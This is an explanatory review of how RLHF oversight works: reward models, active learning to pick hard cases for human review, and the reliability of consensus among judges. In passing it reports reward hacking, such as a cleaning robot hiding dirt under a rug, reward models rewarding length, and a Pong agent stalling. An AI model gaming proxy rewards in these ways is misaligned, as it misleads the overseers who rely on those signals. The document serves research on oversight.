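# Keeping human judgement in AI oversight: active learning, expert review of hard cases, and the limits of consensus

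## Why human feedback runs short as AI systems grow

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check its output and developers use those checks to correct it. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, much of this checking consists of a person reading two answers to the same question and marking the better one. Developers collect these verdicts in bulk and use them to train the model, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). However, a widely used model produces far more answers than people can read, and some are too difficult for the people who read them to judge. One response is to keep collecting human verdicts throughout a system's life, but to leave ordinary cases to an automated judge and have people review the cases where its verdict is uncertain.

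Other ways of steering a model face the same shortage because they also need skilled people. *Scaling Up AI Alignment* (Singh, 2026) reviews the main ones, including hand-written filters on a model's inputs and outputs and teams who attack a model to find its faults.

### How comparisons train a model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take an example from PRISM, a collection of people's reactions to different chatbots. When a person asks who the president of South Africa is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer, and that choice is a preference label. Most people can tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write a good one themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement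 Learning from Human Preferences*, also found that people are more consistent when they compare options than when they score them on a scale.

Nobody can compare every pair of answers that a model might write, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the verdicts. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score, for a question and an answer taken together. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects scores with choices. If answer A has the score s(A) and answer B has the score s(B), then

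P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

The probability that a person picks A over B is the logistic function of s(A) − s(B), where s is the score. Equal scores give a 50% chance that the person picks A. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and four points 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

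Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the person's choice. If the reward model scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when they chose B. In the second case, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

Predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so a score on its own carries no information about quality. The labels are also relative. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

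Once the reward model works, the developers no longer need a person to judge every answer. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Liu and colleagues write the goal as the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is a weight that the developers choose, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of an earlier reference version.

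The saving in human time can be very large. Christiano and colleagues asked people to judge less than 1% of what their game-playing and simulated-robot systems did, and one simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Their contractors watched clips of one or two seconds and averaged three to five seconds per pair. Anyone can see which of two robots is closer to a backflip, but comparing two long answers about tax law takes more time and may require a lawyer.

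### Two shortages under one name

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" for one of its research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The best measure of the robot's work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours, but nobody will do that after every training episode. The robot has to learn from signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it can pass that check by hiding the mess under a rug. Oversight is limited here by the user's time, not by their ability to judge the office.

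In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use the term for a different problem, supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at ...". They describe a language model that has memorised more medical research than any one clinician, along with a good deal of debunked research and uninformed social media posts. The challenge is for a group of people without medical training to get only sound advice from it, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. Giving them more time does not solve this, because they lack the knowledge to tell good advice from bad.

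Later writers often put both problems under the same heading. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, lists them as the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour being evaluated. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a similar distinction between raters' errors. It classes mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, but it treats it as a fundamental problem that people judge hard examples poorly even with full information and plenty of time.

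The safety team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, prefers the name "amplified oversight" for the problem of difficulty. The team explained in 2024 that the word "scalable" suggests handling large numbers of situations, while its research concerns the quality of supervision in any single situation and does not necessarily extend to large numbers. A footnote in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point. The laboratory's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target as feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. Its example is a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify the whole contract, but if a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can check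 those lines quickly. Without such help, the contract is also a problem of volume, because reviewers could have checked a great many short answers in the same time.

The shortage of human time for oversight has no name of its own. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known work on how people could keep up with large volumes of AI output, for instance when AI systems do AI research and produce programs and experiments by themselves. That may well be right for programs and experiments, but it would be too strong for preference labels, because Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a system could request human verdicts only where they would be most useful for learning.

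### Why the feedback cannot stop

A reward model is reliable on answers that resemble the ones people compared. Suppose people compare answers from a chatbot's January version, and the reward model predicts their choices well. Training then pushes the chatbot towards higher scores, and by March its answers are unlike January's, perhaps longer or more confident in tone. The reward model now has to extrapolate, and some of its scores are too high and others too low. These errors do not cancel out, because training steers the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, including those scored too high by mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a familiar case in which people reward informative answers, which tend to be long, and the reward model may end up rewarding length.

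In one variant of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when the labels stop by collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout it. On the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The labels in this test came from the game's true score, not from human raters, so careless rating cannot explain the failure. The labels were correct, but they covered only an early stage of play and not the way the system played later.

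This is good evidence for the mechanism, though it comes from simple games and systems that are tiny by today's standards. The public evidence for language models is thinner. Lambert calls the need for labels on the current model's own answers "not well documented", and cites some direct research and company reports of repeated training rounds as evidence for that need.

The penalty for drift slows the problem down, but it also holds back changes that would be real improvements. Feedback can continue at a declining rate. Christiano and colleagues asked about half as many questions per unit of time after twice as much training. Even perfect verdicts during training would leave a reason to keep checking a system after release because, as Google DeepMind's safety team notes, it may behave in ways its overseers would reject when it meets situations unlike those in its training.

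### The feedback loop

A scheme that answers both the shortage of people and the ageing of their labels runs as a loop:

1. The AI system produces outputs.
2. An automated judge scores each output, with some measure of confidence. The judge may be the reward model or an AI judge, which is a model that rates another model's output in place of a person.
3. A selection rule picks cases for people to look at, typically those where the judge is least sure.
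4. People judge those cases, and a procedure such as a majority vote turns their judgements into one consensus label per case.
5. Developers retrain the judge and the AI system on the new labels, and the changed system produces the next outputs.

Amodei and colleagues already proposed the core of this, which is to use the expensive measure occasionally and an imperfect substitute often. One simple way to measure confidence is to repeat a rating. Jain and colleagues built an automated fact-checker that rates each sentence 50 times and uses the share of valid ratings that match the most common one as its confidence.

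Suppose a system produces one million outputs and its developers can afford 10,000 human judgements. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs from about one dollar to more than ten, and an AI judgement less than one cent. At those prices, human labels for every output would cost from about $1 million to more than $10 million, while AI judgements would cost less than $10,000.

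If one person judges each case, people see 1% of the outputs. If three people judge each case, so that their judgements can be combined, the budget covers 3,333 cases, or a third of 1%. The automated judge decides the rest. If it is wrong on only 2% of those, nearly 20,000 bad verdicts go through without human review, about twice the number of human judgements in the budget.

Sending people every doubtful case would also exceed the budget. Jain and colleagues sent people 280 of 1,918 sentences, about 15%, using one of the most accurate confidence thresholds they tried. The same share of a million outputs would be 146,000 cases. The developers therefore have to choose among the doubtful cases, and the best choices are those whose labels will help the judge handle many similar cases. They also need to use part of the 10,000 for a random sample of cases where the judge was sure, or they will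 never learn how often it is confidently wrong.

### Three sorts of hard case

A reward model's low confidence can have several causes. When the model gives each of two answers a nearly 50% chance of being preferred, the answers may be about equally good. The model may also have been trained on too little data about the subject, people may be evenly divided over it, or the raters may have been guessing when they gave the labels. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the probability alone doesn't show which one applies.

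Cases that are hard because the training labels barely cover the topic are the easiest to deal with. For example, a reward model trained mostly on labels about cooking and travel may struggle to score two sets of instructions for adjusting bicycle gears, though any experienced cyclist would pick the right set at once. The difficulty lies entirely with the model, and labels from a few cyclists will reduce it.

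More labels help much less on contested questions of taste or value. For example, one answer might argue that eating meat is wrong, while another sets out both positions and declines to choose. Raters can understand both answers completely and still split evenly. A thousand more raters would measure the split more precisely but would not resolve it. The basic Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a single score for all raters, so it cannot distinguish lasting disagreement from random error. Somebody has to decide whose view should count, or whether the system should answer different people differently.

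The most awkward case is a technical claim beyond the raters' knowledge. For example, raters with no medical training may have to compare two answers that give different maximum doses of a drug for a patient with failing kidneys. If they split at random, the reward model's low confidence at least marks the question as a problem. But they may also agree for a bad reason. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that raters who have trouble evaluating the content may fall back on choosing the longer answer. Their labels are then consistent, so the reward model learns to predict them with high confidence and the question is never sent to a pharmacist.

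Whether raters can judge a claim depends on who they are. Bowman and colleagues hired five people to answer specialised exam questions, and one of them, working without AI help, got 84% right, compared with 57% for the other four. Choosing better raters would solve many such cases, but not those where no available expert knows the answer. Some questions, such as whether vaccination should be compulsory, involve both medical facts that most raters cannot check and values on which they differ.

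### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical theory shows what must follow if its assumptions hold, such as the assumption that raters make mistakes independently. In experiments on stored labels, researchers hide existing human verdicts and reveal them as an algorithm requests them. Researchers can repeat these comparisons between methods at little expense, but stored labels cannot show how raters tire, learn or react to a stream of difficult cases. Experiments with live raters can show this, but they usually cover a short period and a single task. Accounts of systems in use show that a scheme is workable at full scale, but seldom show what would have happened without it. Studies of the raters themselves show how far labels depend on who gives them and under what conditions. Public voting and deliberation can show where people with different values agree, but agreement does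 not guarantee that they are right about facts.

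## Theory: how a learner chooses which cases to ask about

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next. A toy problem shows how many labels this can save. Suppose a filter gives every chatbot answer a rudeness score between 0 and 1, people object to any answer that scores above some fixed cutoff, and developers want to find that cutoff to within 0.001. They first ask people about an answer that scores 0.5. If people accept it, the cutoff is higher, so the developers next ask about an answer that scores 0.75. Each verdict halves the remaining range, so ten verdicts narrow it to 1/1,024. If the developers asked about randomly chosen answers instead, they would need on the order of 1,000 labels to get two answers very close to the cutoff, one on each side.

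Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, give the general result that the number of labels needed to reach an error rate of ε is proportional to 1/ε with random labelling and to log(1/ε) with binary search. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many random labels, but only three or four more steps of binary search.

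This holds only if every verdict is right and the true rule has the assumed form, here a single cutoff. One wrong verdict sends the search into the wrong half of the range, and it never returns to the other half. If people also object to grovelling answers that score below 0.1, a search for one cutoff may never reveal it. Zhu (2023) notes in a doctoral dissertation, *Interactive Machine Learning*, that most guarantees for active learning rely on low noise and simple classes of model.

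Even when both conditions hold, the saving in questions can disappear. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) recounts Sanjoy Dasgupta's finding that this can happen when a rule picks out an interval instead of everything above a cutoff. If people object only to scores between two unknown points 0.001 apart, every verdict is "acceptable" until a question lands between them, which may take 1,000 questions. Rare faults in an AI system pose the same difficulty, because active learning can trace the edge of a fault with few questions only after somebody has found the first example.

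### Rules for choosing the next question

A reward model has no line to bisect, so a selection rule has to estimate from the model's predictions which label would help most. The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the case with the least certain prediction. If p is the predicted probability that people prefer answer A, one measure of uncertainty is the entropy in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

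Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.29 bits when p is 0.95, and 0 when the prediction is certain. Truong's Stanford lecture slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, list two alternatives to entropy. Margin sampling picks the case with the smallest difference between the two most likely labels, and least-confidence sampling picks the case whose most likely label has the lowest probability. With only two labels, all three measures rank cases identically. They can rank cases differently if raters may also declare a tie. For example, margin sampling would pick a case with predictions of 50%, 50% and 0% over one with predictions of 40%, 30% and 30%, while entropy sampling would pick the second.

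Uncertainty sampling needs only one model and almost no extra computation. But it can do worse than random selection, according to *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a mathematical review of how models learn from people's corrections to images.

Query by committee uses several models and picks the cases on which they disagree most. If V(y) of C models vote for label y, the disagreement is

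vote entropy = −Σ (V(y)/C) log₂(V(y)/C)

with the sum running over the possible labels. Three models that split two to one score 0.92 bits, and three that agree score 0. Counting votes throws away their strength, so predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 count as much disagreement as predictions of 0.05 and 0.95.

Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) uses the probabilities themselves. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, write it for a group of K preference models as

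BALD = H(average of p₁, …, p_K) − average of H(p₁), …, H(p_K)

The table applies the formula to two models.

| Predictions | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1 bit | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 bits |

The average prediction is 0.5 in each of the first three rows, so uncertainty sampling ranks them equally. BALD measures how much one label is expected to reveal about which model is right. If two models predict 0.05 and 0.95 and are equally credible at the start, there is 1 bit of doubt about which is right. If a person then prefers A, the odds become 19 to 1 for the model that predicted 0.95, and the doubt falls by 0.71 bits to 0.29. When both models predict 0.5, either verdict fits them equally well,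 so the label removes no doubt.

### Too little data or divided opinion

Truong's slides distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the labels. This distinction separates two kinds of hard case. There are few labels on bicycle gears, so several versions of a reward model may fit them equally well and still make opposite predictions about a new pair of answers. BALD is then high, and a new label will help. Many people have already labelled answers on eating meat and split evenly, so well-trained models should all predict about 0.5. BALD is then close to zero, and the rule selects a different case to label next.

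BALD compares models' predictions with each other and does not directly measure human judgement. If the models have all seen too little data, they may all predict 0.5, which gives a score of zero even though labels would help. The score is also zero when the raters all made the same mistake and every model learned it, so BALD does not help find such cases.

The models also have to disagree wherever the data leave the answer uncertain, which is hard to achieve with language models. Training a large model several times costs too much, so Melo and colleagues train several small networks on top of one frozen language model. If the frozen model doesn't represent a distinction, none of the small networks can make it.

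Developers usually send questions to raters in batches, and this causes another problem. BALD scores each question as if it were the only one, so the top 100 may include 50 nearly identical questions about bicycle gears, even though the first few labels would have settled the rest. Melo and colleagues add a term to the score that is higher for prompts unlike those already chosen. Their rule cut the labels needed on two sets of stored preferences by about 33% and 68% compared with random selection.

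### Why near-ties look informative

Optimal design, a branch of statistics concerned with planning experiments, takes a different approach and values a set of questions by how precisely the answers would pin down the reward model. In the simplest version, an answer's score is a weighted sum of numerical features, and the weights are unknown. Liu, Shi and Sun's 2026 survey gives the Fisher information that one comparison contributes about those weights:

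I = p(1 − p) x xᵀ

Here x is the list of differences between the two answers' features, and the matrix x xᵀ represents the direction in which the answers differ. D-optimal design chooses the set of comparisons for which the sum of these matrices has the largest determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. A hundred similar comparisons give information about only one direction, so the rule favours comparisons that cover different directions.

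The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when people are equally likely to choose either answer, 0.0475 when 95% would choose the same one, and 0.0099 when 99% would. For the same difference in features, a tie is therefore about five times as informative as a comparison that 95% of people would decide the same way. Noisy measurements are normally worth less, and a tie has the noisiest label, but it is also where the probability of choosing an answer changes fastest as that answer's score rises. Information is the square of this slope divided by the variance of the label. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the slope and the variance both equal p(1 − p), which leaves p(1 − p).

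The learner gains almost nothing from a tie between two paraphrases of the same answer, because their features barely differ (x is nearly zero). A tie between a short, blunt answer and a long, kind one is much more useful because it shows how much kindness makes up for bluntness. If the answers differ in only one feature, the most informative comparison is one that about 92% of people would decide the same way, rather than a tie.

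People's verdicts are also least reliable on near-ties, both under the Bradley-Terry formula and in the similar model of raters in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023). When one answer leads by two points, 88% of raters choose it, and the majority among three independent raters is right 96% of the time. When the lead is a tenth of a point, 52.5% choose the higher-scoring answer, and a majority vote needs about 1,100 raters to be right 95% of the time. A near-tie can therefore be a good question for estimating the weights, which many other comparisons share, even though settling which answer is better would take a great many raters.

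The case for asking about near-ties also assumes that the formula is accurate near 50%. Suppose raters cannot perceive a difference of less than half a point and guess instead. The probability then stays at 50% throughout that range, so its slope is zero and the labels carry no information about which answer is better. The formula still gives these comparisons the highest value of p(1 − p), so a design that relies on it will keep sending people questions they cannot judge.

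### What noise does to the savings

Binary search can work even when many labels are wrong. If each rater errs independently a quarter of the time, developers can ask 25 people at each of the ten steps and follow the majority. This takes 250 labels and has a more than 96% chance of finding the cutoff. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy explain that the logarithmic saving in labels remains whenever the chance of a wrong label stays a fixed distance below 50% and the model class contains the best rule.

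In practice, people's verdicts rarely stay that far from an even split. People who agree about an answer that scores 0.9 may split almost evenly over one just above the cutoff. Matti Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that such close splits can force a learner to collect many labels. In the simplest case there is only one question, and the share of people who say yes is either ε above or ε below 50%. Finding out which takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, and choosing questions cleverly cannot help because there is only one to ask. With ε at 0.001, that is on the order of a million labels. Kääriäinen found the same 1/ε² bound for labels with no noise when the true rule lies outside the model class.

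This is a worst case, and most sets of questions don't consist entirely of near coin flips. Hanneke and Yang also study a milder assumption, which limits how many cases can lie close to 50%. Under this assumption, active learning eventually needs fewer labels than random labelling for every model class of limited complexity. Their algorithm estimates how much each case's labels vary, so that it doesn't waste questions on the noisiest cases.

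*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) gives a general limit on how many labels an algorithm can save. If an algorithm sees T cases one after another and has to learn as much as if people had labelled them all, it needs on the order of ηT labels, where η is the error rate of the best model in the class. For preference data η is large, because raters often disagree. Melo and colleagues put agreement between raters at 60% to 75%. Even 75% agreement implies that no model can predict individual verdicts with an error rate below about 15%. This limits the saving to roughly sevenfold, ignoring constant factors, compared with a hundredfold in the search for the cutoff. Consensus labels are easier to predict, but each one requires several verdicts.

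Algorithms can reach this limit in theory. Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that, for every model class, the main term in the number of labels needed is the term for random labelling multiplied by a factor proportional to η. Earlier general guarantees contained an extra factor, such as the disagreement coefficient, which could cancel the gain.

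The disagreement coefficient measures how widely doubt is spread over the cases. It considers all the models that differ from the best one on at most 0.1% of cases, and counts every case on which at least one of them differs from it. With a single cutoff, these cases lie in a narrow band around it and make up 0.2% of the total, which is 2 times the 0.1% limit. The coefficient is the largest such ratio over all choices of limit. With short intervals, each model differs from the best one in a different place, so together they can cover every case, and the ratio is 1,000. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) shows that, when labels are free of noise, the share of cases still in doubt halves after a number of labels roughly proportional to this coefficient and to the complexity of the model class. Each halving therefore takes more labels when doubt is widely spread.

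In a simulation of a robot learning a person's preferences, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that noise increased the number of questions needed but also increased the relative advantage of active selection. In the same simulation, a linear reward model was too simple and stopped improving while it still got more than 10% of preferences wrong, but a more flexible model kept improving.

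### Two remedies: random questions and abstention

The cases a learner chooses to ask about are a biased sample, and some early algorithms could settle on the wrong model even with unlimited labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues correct for this by selecting cases at random with unequal probabilities. A case has a high probability of selection when the models that still fit the data make very different predictions about it. Each label is then weighted by the inverse of that probability, so a case with a 10% chance counts ten times. If every case has some minimum chance of selection, the method converges on the best model in the class, however noisy the labels are. This gives a formal reason to send people some cases on which the automated judge is confident.

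Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy instead let the model decline to answer. They count declining as slightly less than the average error of a random guess, for example 0.49 of an error instead of 0.5. On a question that people answer with yes 50.1% of the time, the best possible guess is wrong 49.9% of the time, so declining already scores better and no label is needed. For the single-cutoff problem, this reduces the number of labels from the order of 1/ε² to the order of log²(1/ε), whatever the noise. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) gives a method that declines only where the true answer is close to a coin flip, and so avoids active learning's tendency to select noisy cases.

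The penalty of 0.49 represents whatever happens to the case next, and the suggested next step in the theory is to ask an expert. That works if the labels were noisy because ordinary raters lacked the knowledge, but if people disagreed because they hold different values, an expert's answer only adds one more opinion.

### Guarantees for preference labels

Earlier theory for preference data mostly gave worst-case guarantees, which are the same whether the comparisons are easy or hard. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give what they believe is the first guarantee that depends on the particular comparisons. Their algorithm must identify the better answer in every pair with high probability, under the Bradley-Terry model. For each pair, it keeps a confidence interval for one answer's lead over the other.

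Standard designs look at how wide these intervals are. Zhao and Jun also consider where they lie. If the estimated lead is 3 points, give or take 2, the interval is wide but the better answer is already clear. If the estimate is 0.2, give or take 0.5, the interval is narrow but includes zero, so either answer could be better. The simpler of their two methods asks about the pair with the largest value of

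half-width of the interval − |estimated lead|

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. One of their examples has d independent comparisons, of which all but one have a lead of 1 and the last has a small lead of ε. A method that shrinks every interval equally needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while theirs needs d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 comparisons and a smallest lead of 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200, before constants.

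The guarantee applies to a more elaborate version of the method. The guarantee's main term depends on the hardest pair, the one with the largest ratio of the estimated lead's variance to the square of the true lead, when the labels are divided optimally among the pairs. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method. If no true lead exceeds four points, their main term is at most about seven times the corresponding quantity in that bound, apart from logarithmic factors and fixed constants.

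The theory assumes that every pair has a better answer. If people are exactly divided over a pair, its interval always includes zero, so once the other pairs are settled, the simple method will use the rest of the budget on that pair. Mistakes on near-ties also lower the score least, because the two answers are almost equally good. Zhao and Jun have reason to care about near-ties because a reward model should rank all the answers, not just find the best one. They leave open how much a language model improves when developers train it on better rankings.

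*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) studies the trained system itself. In the basic method, the system's total shortfall from the best possible behaviour grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. A second version gathers comparisons in batches, so that several people can work at once, and uses optimal design to choose the comparisons. Both versions assume the Bradley-Terry formula.

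### Choosing the person as well as the question

Raters differ in reliability, so an algorithm can also choose whom to ask. A 2011 method by Yan and colleagues, which *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* restates, looks for a case whose prediction is near 50% and an annotator likely to label it accurately. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) found that choosing the rater earned more reward than picking one at random in a simulated task of recommending conferences.

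Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply D-optimal design to both choices together. They give each rater a reliability β for each subject, such as law or music, and multiply the difference between two answers' scores by β before turning it into a probability. The information from one label becomes

I = β² p(1 − p) x xᵀ

where p now depends on β as well. One might expect the most reliable rater always to be the best choice, but Liu and colleagues prove otherwise.

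If a lay rater has a β of 1 and an expert has a β of 3, the expert's label carries nine times as much information when two answers are exactly tied, because p is 0.5 for both raters. When one answer leads by two points, the lay rater chooses it 88% of the time and the expert 99.8% of the time. The factor β² p(1 − p) is then 0.105 for the lay rater and 0.022 for the expert, so the lay rater's label is almost five times as informative. The expert will nearly always choose the better answer whether it leads by two points or four, but the lay rater makes fewer mistakes as the lead grows, so the frequency of those mistakes indicates how large the lead is.

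With enough labels, choosing both the question and the rater gives estimates at least as precise overall as choosing only one of them. This result assumes that the formula is correct and that the raters' reliabilities are known, though developers could estimate the reliabilities from earlier labels. It also treats all labels as equally expensive. If an expert costs more than nine times as much as the lay rater in this example, lay labels are better value even for ties. A natural way to account for cost is to divide the expected benefit by it, although *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* points out that this is not always the best policy over many steps.

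Liu and colleagues conclude that questions about law should not go only to lawyers and judges. The mathematics supports this if lay raters make random errors around the same scores that experts give. If lay raters instead share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, more labels make the estimate more precise but leave it wrong.

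## Theory: what agreement among judges can establish

Once active learning has chosen a case, several people may judge it and disagree. A majority vote is the usual way to combine their verdicts into one consensus label. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. His theorem concerns a question with two answers, one correct, and judges who each independently pick the correct answer with probability p. If p is above one half, a majority of three or more judges (an odd number, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero, also as the group grows.

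A majority of five judges is right when three, four or five of them are right:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Suppose five judges make their errors independently and each is right 70% of the time. The probabilities that exactly three, four and five of them are right are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right 84% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. With 25 judges, the majority is right 98% of the time in the first case and 15% in the second.

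The theorem is correct, but real judges seldom meet its conditions. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible because it rests on unjustified premises. They also argue that the assumption that voters are independent is in basic tension with the assumption that they are competent.

### Shared errors

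Judges often make the same mistakes because they have read the same sources or use the same shortcuts. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this costs. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then n judges are worth

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of the share of judges who are right. For independent judges this variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r. Eleven judges with r = 0.3 are worth 11/4, or 2.75. However many judges join them, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 3.3 here.

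Panels of AI judges have correlations of about this size. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some of those 51 items may have had a faulty gold label, but about half of the wrong answers on them were "contradiction", the right label for only 16.5% of items. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, combined 21 AI judges and estimated that they were worth about 2.6 votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. The panel still did better than any single judge in it.

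In a hypothetical panel of eleven judges, each judge is right on 82.5% of ordinary cases, which make up four fifths of the total, and on only 20% of the rest, which contain something misleading. Each judge is therefore right 70% of the time overall, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. The majority is right on 99% of the ordinary cases and 1% of the misleading ones, or 80% overall. If the judges were each right 70% of the time but made independent errors, a majority of eleven would be right 92% of the time, and a majority of three 78%.

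The same panel illustrates the tension that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe between competence and independence. The judges err independently on any given case, but on a fifth of cases they do worse than chance. They are competent on average across all cases, but their errors are then not independent.

Active learning can make the majority less reliable by raising the share of misleading cases. If a selection rule raises that share from 20% to 60%, the majority is right only 40% of the time, while a single judge is right 45% of the time. The size of the majority can't be used to detect these errors, because about 80% of judges choose the wrong answer on a misleading case and about 82.5% choose the right one on an ordinary case.

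When a reward model is unsure about a case, whether a majority vote of human judges is reliable depends on why the model was unsure. If the model has never seen the subject of bicycle gear adjustment, a majority of cyclists will still judge the answers well. But when two answers are almost equally good, a small majority does little better than a coin flip, and on questions about drug doses, lay raters may all choose the longer answer. Majority voting is therefore weakest on near-ties and on questions that need expertise the raters lack, and uncertainty sampling tends to select both.

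### Estimating each judge's reliability

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method that gives more weight to better judges without needing any gold labels. If several raters have each marked many chatbot answers as safe or unsafe, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority vote on each answer as its provisional label.
2. Compare each rater's verdicts with the provisional labels to estimate how often that rater marks safe answers as unsafe and unsafe answers as safe.
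3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is unsafe.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities in place of the provisional labels, and repeat until the estimates settle.

Step 3 starts from the overall odds that an answer is unsafe. For each rater, it multiplies the odds by the probability of that rater's vote if the answer is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same vote if the answer is safe. For example, an expert who is right 95% of the time marks an answer as unsafe, and two lay raters who are each right 60% of the time mark it as safe. If the odds were initially even, they become 19 × ⅔ × ⅔, or 8.4 to 1. The probability that the answer is unsafe is therefore 89%, although the majority marked it as safe.

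The raters' accuracy can be worked out from how often they agree with each other. In this example, the expert agrees with each of the two lay raters on 59% of answers, and the lay raters agree with each other on 52%. If safe and unsafe answers are equally common and each rater is equally accurate on both, only two possibilities fit these figures. Either the expert is 95% accurate and the lay raters are each 60% accurate, or the expert is 5% accurate and the lay raters are each 40% accurate. Assuming that raters generally do better than chance rules out the second possibility.

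Dawid and Skene also assume that raters' errors are independent given the true label. When this is false, the method can estimate higher accuracy for the less accurate raters. Suppose both lay raters mark every answer that mentions a drug as unsafe and all others as safe, and this rule is right 60% of the time. They then agree with each other on every answer and with the expert on 59%. The best-fitting accuracy estimates are 100% for the lay raters and 59% for the expert. Including some cases with gold labels guards against this.

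The method also assumes that each rater's error rates are the same for every subject, so its estimates are inaccurate for someone who is good on cooking and poor on medicine. It needs many verdicts from each rater and enough overlap between raters to compare them.

### Asking people to predict each other's answers

In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that can find the right answer to a single question even when most people get it wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

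One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most other people to say yes. "Yes" therefore gets fewer votes than people predicted, and "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

Suppose 90% of people say yes to a certain kind of question when the answer is yes, and 60% say yes when the answer is no. People know these two figures but are not certain which situation they are in, so each person predicts that between 60% and 90% will say yes, and the average prediction also falls in that range. The actual share is below the average prediction if the true answer is no and above it if the true answer is yes. Choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted is therefore right in both situations, whereas a majority vote always produces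 "yes", however many people take part.

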